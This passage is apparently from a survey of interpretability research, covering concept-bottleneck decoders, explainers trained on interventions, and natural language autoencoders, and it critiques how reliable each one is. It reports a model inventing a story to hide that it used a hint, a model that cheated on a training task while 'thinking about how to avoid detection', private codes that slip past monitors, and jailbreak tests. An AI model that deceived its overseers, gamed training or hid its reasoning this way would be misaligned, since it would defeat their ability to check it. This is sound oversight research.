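$W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each of 32,768 concepts, so $W_{\text{enc}}h + b$ gives one score per concept. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small set of trainable weights, receives these vectors at its lowest layer, followed by a question in ordinary text.

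Nobody chooses the concepts in advance. For pretraining, Huang and colleagues cut web passages into three pieces of 16 tokens each. The target model reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. With $s_t$ for the tokens of the third piece and $E$ for the encoder, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p(s_t \mid s_{<t},\, E(h_1, \dots, h_{16}))$$

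The encoder and decoder train together, so training favours concepts that help the decoder predict text. After 72 million tokens, the researchers freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as the user's job or marital status.

At this point a concept is only a direction in the activations. To interpret it, an automated procedure collects the passages where the concept is most active and writes a description of what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to predict where the concept will be active in new passages, and the description is scored on how accurate those predictions are.

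### What the bottleneck ensures

The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. All the decoder's information about the target model comes through at most 16 concepts per token, because the decoder has no access to the original activation. An auditor who doubts an answer can inspect these concepts, although there may be up to 320 of them for a 20-token message.

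The decoder can still fill in the rest from its own knowledge, and the concept strengths can leak information that the descriptions don't mention. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) confirms for a related design that accurate predictions don't show that the concepts are faithful. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the target model inferred that the user was a man. The descriptions of the relevant concepts were about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which didn't appear in the conversation. The decoder may have learned that these concepts go with men, but an auditor who read the descriptions might conclude that the target model was representing someone called Jeff.

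The bottleneck also doesn't ensure that the target model used the concepts. Training selects concepts that help the decoder, without testing whether the target model's later layers use them.

### The argument for end-to-end training

Huang and colleagues see the decoder as a first example of end-to-end interpretability, in which researchers turn an interpretability task into a training objective. A system that understands a model's activations should be able to predict what the model does, and researchers can check these predictions automatically on any amount of data. They argue that if an assistant succeeds at a task like this, "its competence implies understanding". Their other proposals include rewarding an agent for finding neurons whose removal changes a given behaviour without affecting others.

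This approach needs few labels, can improve with more data and computing power, and doesn't require anyone to reverse-engineer the whole network first. But its value depends on the training task, and the pretraining task doesn't require much understanding of the target model. The correct answer comes from a web page rather than from the target model, as it did when the oracles practised predicting the words that follow, so a decoder could do well by input recovery. If the page says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the target model expects "Sydney", the loss rewards the decoder for "Canberra".

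Huang and colleagues also trained the decoder to match the target model's predictions. The results were similar but slightly worse, and the interpretability of the concepts stopped improving sooner. The similarity isn't surprising, because a good language model's predictions mostly fit real text. Changing the objective is therefore not enough. The training data would also need many cases where the target model's internal state differs from what a good reader of the text would expect.

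### User attributes, hints and injected concepts

The first test used conversations in which the target model had consistently assumed something about the user. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder on 78 attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. With at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA, which receives whole activations. It did poorly when they replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions by reconstructing each activation from a few of those directions. The bottleneck therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this task when the encoder and decoder had been trained together.

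The test doesn't rule out input recovery. In one example, the system prompt contains "Known detail: user = woman". The decoder receives activations only from the user's message, but the target model's attention can copy the word "woman" into those activations. The comparison didn't include a model that read the whole conversation, which would get this question right.

The hint test has the same problem in a stronger form. Huang and colleagues asked the target model for the 9,950th to the 9,999th prime numbers, which it couldn't give unaided. They then added the correct answer as a hint, so a correct reply showed that the model had used it. When they asked the model whether it had used any shortcuts, it usually made up a story about clever algorithms. The decoders revealed the hint much more often. A version without the bottleneck did best, LatentQA was a close second, and the version with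 16 concepts began to succeed only at 72 million tokens of pretraining.

The activations came from the message that contained the hint. That message called the hint a "top-secret shortcut" and told the model not to mention it and to pretend that it had worked out the answer. The decoder was then asked whether the assistant was using any shortcuts. In one reply it said "Yes, it's using a top-secret shortcut" and added a remark about pretending to have figured it out. LatentQA even quoted the number. A person could have found everything in these replies by reading the prompt.

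The comparison with the target model is also uneven, because that model was told to hide the hint. A fairer baseline would be to give the prompt to a separate copy of the model and ask it what the assistant was doing. A better test would also include hints that the target model ignores, such as a hint that the fifth prime is 12 when the model still answers 11. If a decoder reported a shortcut in that case, it would be detecting that the hint was present, since the model didn't use it.

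The test with injected concepts is much more convincing. For each of 58 concepts, such as oceans or trumpets, Huang and colleagues took the difference in activations between a passage about the concept and an unrelated one. They added this vector to the target model's activations on the message "Hi." and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. The decoder identified the concept far more often than LatentQA or the target model did, although it had never trained on steered activations. The message contains no information about the concept, so that information must have come from the activations. But as with the oracle that detected a "pirate" vector, detecting an added concept doesn't show that the decoder can follow the model's own computations.

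Huang and colleagues also tried prompts that trick the target model into giving dangerous instructions. On average, their decoders recognised the dangerous topic more often than LatentQA or the target model did, but the results varied widely by type of trick.

### Why the model refused

In two further cases, the decoder gave a reason for the target model's behaviour. In the first, the target model refused 50 harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, and usually cited the user's safety. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of the 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a description that included "legal or formal contexts" and "circumstances of responsibility".

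Whether 48 out of 50 is impressive depends on how often that concept is active elsewhere, which Huang and colleagues don't report. If it is active in 45 of 50 harmless requests, it is only 1.07 times as common in refusals (96% against 90%), and finding it there means almost nothing. If it is active in 5 of 50, it is 9.6 times as common in refusals. The high base rate is a serious possibility because the same description begins with "tokens like '.'", which suggests that the concept may respond partly to full stops.

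The harmful requests were mostly about crimes, including bank robbery and bribing officials, so a legal concept might be active because of the topic. Comparing them with harmless requests is therefore not enough either. The most important base rate is for questions about crime that the model answers, such as "What is the penalty for bribing an official?" If the concept is just as active there, its activity doesn't show whether the model refused for legal reasons or the request was simply about a legal subject.

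Huang and colleagues call the agreement between decoder and concept independent evidence, because a different procedure wrote the concept's description. But the decoder gets its information from the same list of concepts. If a legal concept is on the list, a legal answer is unsurprising, whatever caused the refusal. A concept that is active in nearly every case also can't explain why the decoder mentioned liability in only half of its answers. The question's wording may also matter, since legal liability is an obvious way for an assistant to be concerned about itself.

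In the paper's introduction, Huang and colleagues suggest that liability is a hidden factor that influences the model. On the project's web page, they are rightly more cautious, saying only that it "may also play a role" and calling the results preliminary. They point out that it is hard to design an experiment that tests why a model refused. Researchers could run a partial test, though, by deleting the liability concept from the target model's activations and checking whether refusals fall by more than they do after deleting random directions.

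### Why the model thinks 9.11 is larger than 9.9

In the second case, Llama 3.1 8B often makes the well-known mistake of answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, although concepts related to dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time.

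On its own, this evidence is no better than the evidence on refusals. Many people would read 9.11 as a date, so a decoder that recovered the numbers could come up with dates by itself, and there is again no base rate for how often it does so on comparisons that the model gets right. But Meng and colleagues had already intervened on the model in 2024 and found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake. This is evidence that the target model uses something connected with dates, which makes the decoder's answer credible.

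The intervention supplies nearly all of that credibility. One success on a question researchers had already answered is also weak evidence of how often the decoder is right about causes. Dates may also be only part of the explanation. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studies the same model's failure on 9.8 and 9.11, attributes it to the prompt's format, and repairs it in the attention heads. The two accounts are compatible if the format affects how strongly the date neurons respond, but "it was thinking of dates" would then be incomplete.

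### Training on the results of experiments

If interventions provide the best evidence, an obvious next step is to train an explainer to predict their results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, do this for two kinds of experiment, and also train explainers to describe features. In each case, they run an established method on the target model, write its result as a sentence, and fine-tune an explainer to produce that sentence. The target model stays fixed, so when a model "explains itself", a fine-tuned copy explains the original.

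For feature descriptions, the explainer receives a direction from a sparse autoencoder and must describe the inputs that activate it. The correct answers come from an existing database of automatic descriptions. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to those descriptions on features outside its training set, compared with 58.5 for reusing the description of the most similar training feature. The task tests whether the explainer can identify what activates a feature, not whether it knows how the feature affects the target model. The labels are also noisy. Of 100 zero-scoring answers that the researchers examined, only about 27% were real mistakes by the explainer, and more than 40% were due to bad labels.

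The second task is activation patching, the swap between inputs described earlier. The target model reads "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. The researchers replace its activations at one token, over a block of eight or nine layers, with activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the original text, the token and layers, and the inserted activation. It must predict whether the output changes, and to what.

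The third task, input ablation, removes part of the text. The target model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer receives the same prompt but no activations, and must say how the answer would change without the hint.

The table shows how often, as a percentage, each explainer got the whole answer right. The fourth column is for explainers that Li and colleagues trained and tested without the inserted activation.

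| Target model | Explainer | Patching | Patching, no activation | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Copy of Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | – | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 41.7 | – | 56.7 |

Without fine-tuning, no copy got more than 9% right on either task, so the fine-tuning worked. Each target model's own copy also explained it best. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can.

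### What the copy knows

For patching, the fourth column shows that an explainer that never saw the inserted activation scored only about four points lower for each target model. A copy of the target without the activation still beat the other model with it, by 59.9 to 54.1 when the target was Qwen and by 45.2 to 41.7 when it was Llama. Most of the copy's lead therefore doesn't depend on reading the activation.

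A copy of the target model can already produce the target's answer to the original text, and it can combine this with general rules about where a patch matters. Li and colleagues balanced their data to weaken such rules, but some remained. In the training data for Llama, patches to the original answer's place in the list changed the output in 1,266 of 1,318 cases in the second quarter of the layers, but in only 16 of 149 cases in the last quarter. An explainer can learn this pattern and predict many outcomes correctly without reading anything from the activation.

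This is more than guessing, because a rule about which layers matter is a fact about the target model, and researchers need interventions to discover it. But an auditor who asks about one activation would get a prediction based mainly on the text and the location.

The effects of input ablation are even easier to explain without any view of the mechanism. A copy of the target model can answer the question as though the hint were absent, and its answer will usually match the one the target model gives without the hint. This is a useful prediction of behaviour, but it contains no information about how the hint changed the target model's answer, and anyone with access to that model could get the same result by deleting the hint and running it again.

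For feature descriptions, the copy's advantage seems to come from sharing the target model's coordinates. Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the target model, scored 77.0, as good as the copy's 76.2. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 when the map between the two models' coordinates started out random, and 74.1 when the researchers trained the map beforehand. Explainers generally performed better when their activations were more similar to the target model's. An auditor could use a close relative of the target model instead of a copy, which may help if the copy shares a hidden aim with the target.

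### Following the model instead of the labels

A copy might also be repeating what its labels taught it. To test this, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3 8B on explanations of its own original behaviour, with a penalty for changing that behaviour. The behaviour changed somewhat anyway, which gave them a disagreement set on which the labels fitted the old model but not the new one.

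On those cases, the explanations matched the model's new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, they fitted the old behaviour better. So training on fixed labels can produce explanations that match the model's current behaviour, at least while the labels agree closely enough with that behaviour. When the researchers controlled the level of agreement directly, the effect appeared at 70% and disappeared at 60%.

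They also patched activations to see whether behaviour and explanation depend on the same internal state. Patches that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests shared computation, but a shortcut based on the answer could produce the same result. If the model follows the rule "if my answer matches the hint, say that removing the hint would change my answer", any patch that moves the answer away from the hint will also change the explanation. The rule is often right, but it fails whenever the model would have chosen the hinted answer without the hint.

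### Labels that the text can't predict

The most direct evidence on shortcuts comes from a simpler task. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to report the value of one of their own neurons at a given token. After training on the neuron's ordinary values, the models gave reports on new text that correlated highly with the true values. The researchers then set the neuron to other values while the model ran. For neurons in late layers, except at the last token, the reports no longer tracked the neuron at all. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

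Their remedy is to set the neuron to a random value $v$ during training and reward the model for reporting $v$. If $\hat{a}(x)$ is the model's report for text $x$, and $\ell$ measures the error, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(\hat{a}(x \mid a := v),\, v\big)\right]$$

Because $v$ is random, it can't be predicted from the text, so only a report that depends on the neuron can keep the loss low. Training with this loss, the ordinary loss and a penalty for changing the model's other behaviour removed most of the bypass in the middle layers. It also made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

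Tang and colleagues break the link between text and label, which is the important difference from the patching task. Li and colleagues train on the results of interventions in that task, but the text and the location still predict many of those results. Researchers could reduce this predictability by rebalancing the patching data until an explainer without access to the activation does no better than chance.

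The remedy generalised to other token positions but not to neurons or layers outside the training set, and Tang and colleagues accept that the result resembles a probe. They also tried naming sparse autoencoder features by their descriptions, hoping this would help the model report on new ones. The model could report on new features in ordinary text but not when the researchers switched the features on and off, so its apparent success came from guessing which concepts suited the text.

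## Explanations scored by rebuilding the activation

Most of the explainers described so far learn from labels that researchers have to get from the text, the target model's behaviour or experiments. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoids most of this work by using the activation as its own label. Training rewards the verbalizer's description when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. However, a description can pass this test and still be wrong about the activation.

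### How an NLA learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text about a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one word in the prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the verbalizer's explanation as input, and a learned map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

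With $h$ for the activation, $AV$ for the verbalizer, $z$ for its explanation and $AR$ for the reconstructor, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right]$$

Every activation is first scaled to length 1, so an NLA, like an activation oracle, loses anything the target model encodes in the length.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to estimate the original activations from the explanations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement because it picks words one at a time, and the error can't pass back through those choices. For each activation it writes several explanations, each explanation earns the reward $-\|h - AR(z)\|^2$, and the update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style before this stage.

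To judge the result, researchers compare this loss with $\mathcal{L}_0$, the loss from always guessing the average activation. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the share of $\mathcal{L}_0$ that the NLA removes:

$$\text{FVE} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the constant guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the constant guess's error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 0.8 after it. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

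### Starting from another model's guesses

Plain copies of the target model write nonsense at first, because they have never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict the next words and what it must be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's answer from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's answer.

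Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so these answers are one model's guesses about what another would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt "leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They used mostly web text in the hope of limiting these biases, since it gives Claude no assistant character to speculate about.

The most likely bias is toward what a thoughtful reader would infer from the text. In the earlier example of 12 × 3 − 6, Claude would probably write that the model has computed 36, even if the target model computed 10 instead, so the warm-start examples would not teach the verbalizer to report the 10. Reinforcement learning could teach it later if mentioning the 10 improved the reconstruction, but the style penalty pulls the verbalizer back toward Claude's way of writing.

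The score also doesn't show whether an NLA began with a poor starting text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which NLAs with different starting texts reached similar reconstruction accuracy, even though their explanations differed in plausibility.

### What a good score certifies

A high score shows that the text is enough for this particular reconstructor to rebuild most of the activation, but not that any single claim in the text is true. The reconstruction also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and an intermediate value such as 36 may make up so little of the vector that losing it barely affects the score.

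The simplest way to score well without describing the activation is to copy the context. The reconstructor consists of the target model's layers, so it can process copied text much as the target model did. Given "12 × 3 − 6 =", it might compute the same intermediate value and rebuild that part of the activation, even though the explanation never mentioned the value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote the context word for word. An explanation can't quote the whole context, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer, but the last few sentences may be enough.

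Existing NLAs don't seem to succeed by plain copying. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested an NLA released for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reconstructor scored 0.84 when it read the NLA's explanations and 0.27 when it read the original text. Part of the gap arises because the reconstructor was trained on explanations, not raw text, but Dingeto attributes most of it to information in the explanations. The explanations could still summarise the context, which would also be input recovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of informativeness.

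The two models could also develop a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets words differently from a human reader. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE went up. To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered finished explanations and measured the reconstruction again. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and these drops didn't grow during training.

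Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result on a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. Paraphrasing an explanation with an outside model typically moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as swapping in an explanation of a different conversation did, though one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25% as far. Shuffling the explanation's words moved it 15.2% as far.

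This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact phrasing, but paraphrasing and shuffling can't detect a code carried by the content of the claims. If the two models had come to use "mirror" as a signal for something unrelated, a French translation would have "miroir" in the same place, and the reconstructor could probably still decode it.

The remaining way to score well is to get the gist right and invent the details, and this one is common.

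### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims about the input text and check each one. For a text about Korean royal records, the NLA's explanation correctly gave the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but incorrectly described the text as naming a particular source. In general, claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and most of the false claims were related to the text.

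They then deleted one claim at a time. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true, so they advise reading NLA explanations for recurring themes.

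That is sensible advice, but a wrong guess that suits the theme could also recur, because neighbouring activations share most of their context. These checks also cover only claims about the text, and nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

Lek and colleagues measured how common false details are in four NLAs that Anthropic released and three that they trained with the same method. A language model compared every claim with the source text and marked it as supported, contradicted or unsupported. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The table shows the share of claims marked as contradicted or unsupported.

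| Target model | Anthropic's NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA (a variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The other two released NLAs, for larger models, had rates of about 76%. Yet the same explanations were informative enough that another language model, given only an explanation and ten candidate passages, picked the passage that came next at least 96% of the time.

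These rates measure confabulation only approximately. "Unsupported" includes any claim that the text neither states nor implies, so a correct report that the target model had used 10 as an intermediate value would count against the NLA. The warm start also encourages guesses about the next words, which the text so far can't confirm. But neither exception explains why the NLA gave three wrong names for one singer.

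Studies disagree on whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while Lek and colleagues found that claims became less reliable as the FVE rose in their own runs. The two groups used different models and judges. Both found that better reconstruction did not reduce false claims, even though true claims contribute more to the score.

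### A reward for partial information

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Many activations can get the same explanation $z$, and the reconstructor has to give one answer for all of them. If $\mu(z)$ is their average, the lowest expected loss is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

so the explanation earns credit only for changing the average. Suppose activations point left, right, up or down equally often. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the loss stays at 2, as if there were no explanation.

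Their variant, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. The noisy copy might look equally like "right" and "up". The explanation "horizontal" is then rewarded because it lets the reconstructor choose "right".

Flow-NLAs were about as informative overall as the retrained NLAs and had fewer false claims, as the table shows. Still, more than 60% of the Flow-NLAs' claims lacked support. Like the old reward, the new one doesn't compare claims with the text. Lek and colleagues accept that other differences between the runs may explain some of the improvement.

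### Changing one claim at a time

A false detail would matter less if the score at least depended on the true ones. To test this, Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA's explanations, changed each to a false alternative and rebuilt the activation. If $\tilde{r}$ is the score, $z$ the original explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ the same text with claim $c$ changed, the claim's effect is

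$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if this drop exceeds a threshold. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02. About 98% of the specific claims could therefore have been different with hardly any effect on a score of 0.84.

This works only if the edits leave the surrounding words unchanged. Dingeto tried another language model that often rewrote those words too, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were.

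Dingeto describes the 2% as a lower bound, because the reconstruction isn't very sensitive. In a separate control, the activation definitely encoded a topic, but the test detected it only 28% of the time. If the main test missed as much, the true share would be about 7%. About three quarters of the claims in a random sample were also false, and a good reconstructor should ignore false claims. Even so, roughly a quarter of the claims should have been grounded, several times more than Dingeto found.

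What the score does depend on is clear from changing the whole explanation:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.75 |
| Blank out words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Blank out the words that carry content | 0.04 |

So the reconstruction depends on the content words as a group, but almost none of the specific claims affects it individually. Dingeto attributes this to the activation lacking most of the details. Linear probes could rarely recover them, and did about three times better on the gist. If Dingeto is right, the verbalizer gets mainly a theme from the activation and invents plausible details to fit a prompt that asks for several snippets and a style full of examples.

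### Private codes in invented stories

To find out what happens when the details are present, Dingeto built small target models that read stories from a template. Each story names a person, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. The NLA reads an activation from the middle of the story, before the activity and ending appear, so the activation can't contain them. The table shows one story. RECAP is Dingeto's remedy, and each drop is how far the score fell when Dingeto changed that word.

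| Fact | Truth | Standard NLA | Drop | NLA after RECAP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| Activity (later) | juggle | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| Ending (later) | bead | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

The standard explanation scored 0.94 for this story, although four of its five facts are wrong. The reconstruction hardly depends on the true name but does depend on "market", "mirror" and "paint". "Paint" is the clearest sign of a code. The activation can't contain the activity, so the reconstructor must be getting some other information from the word.

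Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. Where there had been codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The reconstruction still depended on true claims, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

Codes form unusually easily in this setting because the verbalizer has to fill five slots from short lists of words, and it can't know the correct facts for two of those slots. Dingeto reports the swap for the invented stories but not for the released NLA, whose problem seems to be missing detail. Still, an independent reconstructor is the right test for codes that survive a paraphrase, and anyone who trains an NLA could run it.

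### Training the target model to be readable

Some obvious fixes failed. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims raised the reward it earned, but the audit found no more grounded claims than before. Training the target model to produce activations closer to their reconstructions removed details that a probe could previously read from them.

RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) also changes the target model, but it uses facts from outside. While the model learns to predict text, small linear predictors have to read chosen facts from one of its layers. Training adjusts the model and the predictors together to minimise

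$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, the second is the predictors' error on the chosen facts, and $w$ sets how much that error counts. The model can lower the second term only by keeping those facts easy to read. Dingeto then discards the predictors and trains a new NLA in the usual way. In the invented stories, the new NLAs got the chosen facts right almost every time and showed no codes. The target models predicted text almost as well as before.

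The gains were smaller on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. Dingeto chose 64 common words, and the model had to keep a readable record of which ones had occurred in the preceding text. New probes could then detect the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for an ordinary model. Of the words that the new verbalizer listed, 44% had occurred in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. The reconstruction still depended on many false words, so RECAP had not removed everything that looks like a code.

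Prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, which was within the noise and means the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or about 13% to 18% less probability. Most of the benefit was gone after 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although applying the extra loss at every tenth step preserved much of it.

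RECAP's main limit is that someone has to choose the facts in advance. It gave no advantage in checking claims about words outside the chosen set, and adding it to a finished model requires more training. An auditor who knows what to look for can use a probe, which on Pythia was more reliable than the verbalizer. An NLA is attractive because it might reveal something nobody thought to ask about. RECAP also doesn't make the target model use the facts it stores. When Dingeto replaced the activation, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

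### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Denamganaï gives a general reason why these explanations can be so informative and so unreliable. The verbalizer is trained to help rebuild one activation, but its training never requires a text that would rule out a false description of that activation.

To separate the two abilities, Denamganaï used the NLA's own reconstructor for a generous test, in which the better of two texts is the one that rebuilds a vector closer to the real activation. The NLA's explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. A second model then rewrote the explanation with a single claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval is 47% to 73%.

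The 60.2% may understate the judge's accuracy. Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true, but Lek and colleagues found no support for more than 90% of the claims from Anthropic's Qwen NLA. If the original claim was false, the judge had to choose between two false claims and could be expected to score only 50%. The angles between vectors don't depend on this assumption. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the judge was more sensitive to wording than to facts.

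Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, extend the argument by imagining an explanation with two parts. One part lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list identifies the state, and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The claim characterises the state by giving its role. Replacing the claim with a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

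By contrast, an intervention can test what an internal state does. In Šekrst and Geld's example, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had played some other role, replacing it would not have changed the answer this way.

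Claims about what a state does attract the most attention. For example, Anthropic reported in its public announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task and that NLAs showed the model "thinking about how to avoid detection". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion tests don't support such claims, because the tests covered only claims about the input text.

One reply is that editing an explanation and steering the target model with the resulting change in the rebuilt activation can alter the model's output in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence that the words pick out a state that affects the output. They add that this evidence comes from the model's behaviour rather than the explanation's score, because another wording that led to the same vector would have scored just as well.

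Identifying a state is often enough for an explanation to be useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the only apparent cue in the user's message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and confirmed it by finding examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The explanations only had to suggest where to look, even if they were wrong about what the state was doing. A tool for generating hypotheses can often be wrong and still be useful, as long as the hypotheses are easy to check.

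Šekrst and Geld argue that checking is hardest where auditors most want help, because nobody can look up whether a production model is hiding an aim or believes it is being tested. They therefore want reports to list identifying and characterising claims separately and to give the rate of false claims among the checkable ones. They also propose testing a characterising claim by editing it and rebuilding the activation. If the result doesn't change, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the auditor steers the target model with the difference and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Dingeto's audit covered details of the text and not claims about purpose, but if the results are similar for those, very few will reach the steering step.

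## Whether verbalizers report hidden reasoning or rebuild it from the answer

Anyone who knows a problem and its answer can usually invent plausible steps between them. A verbalizer can do this too if it recovers an arithmetic problem from an activation and guesses the answer, without reading any steps from the activation. Šekrst and Geld compare this with people's reports about their own minds, which can sound right even when some other process governed the behaviour.

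The difference matters most for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. People can at least partly monitor written reasoning, but a model also takes steps inside a single forward pass (the run through its layers that produces the next token), and those steps leave no text to check.

### Competition problems answered without working

In 2026, researchers tested whether verbalizers can report such steps. They gave three open models about 900 easy competition problems, roughly 600 from American middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school ones, and made the models answer immediately. They then ran the NLAs that Anthropic had released for these models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) on the activation at the last position before the answer. Five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each explanation, mainly on these points:

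- Output: whether a reader could tell from the explanation what the model would answer
- Method: whether it describes the approach that the model took
- Values: whether it reports results that the model worked out along the way
- Coherence: whether its reasoning holds together and ends at the model's answer
- Mistake: whether it pinpoints an error behind a wrong answer

Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so many of their answers may have been guesses with no reasoning behind them. The researchers therefore focused on the 123 easiest problems, and each model solved 45 of these. Qwen's NLA was close to useless. The table shows the share of the other two NLAs' explanations that met each description.

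| The explanation | Gemma right | Gemma wrong | Llama right | Llama wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out the output from other candidates | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
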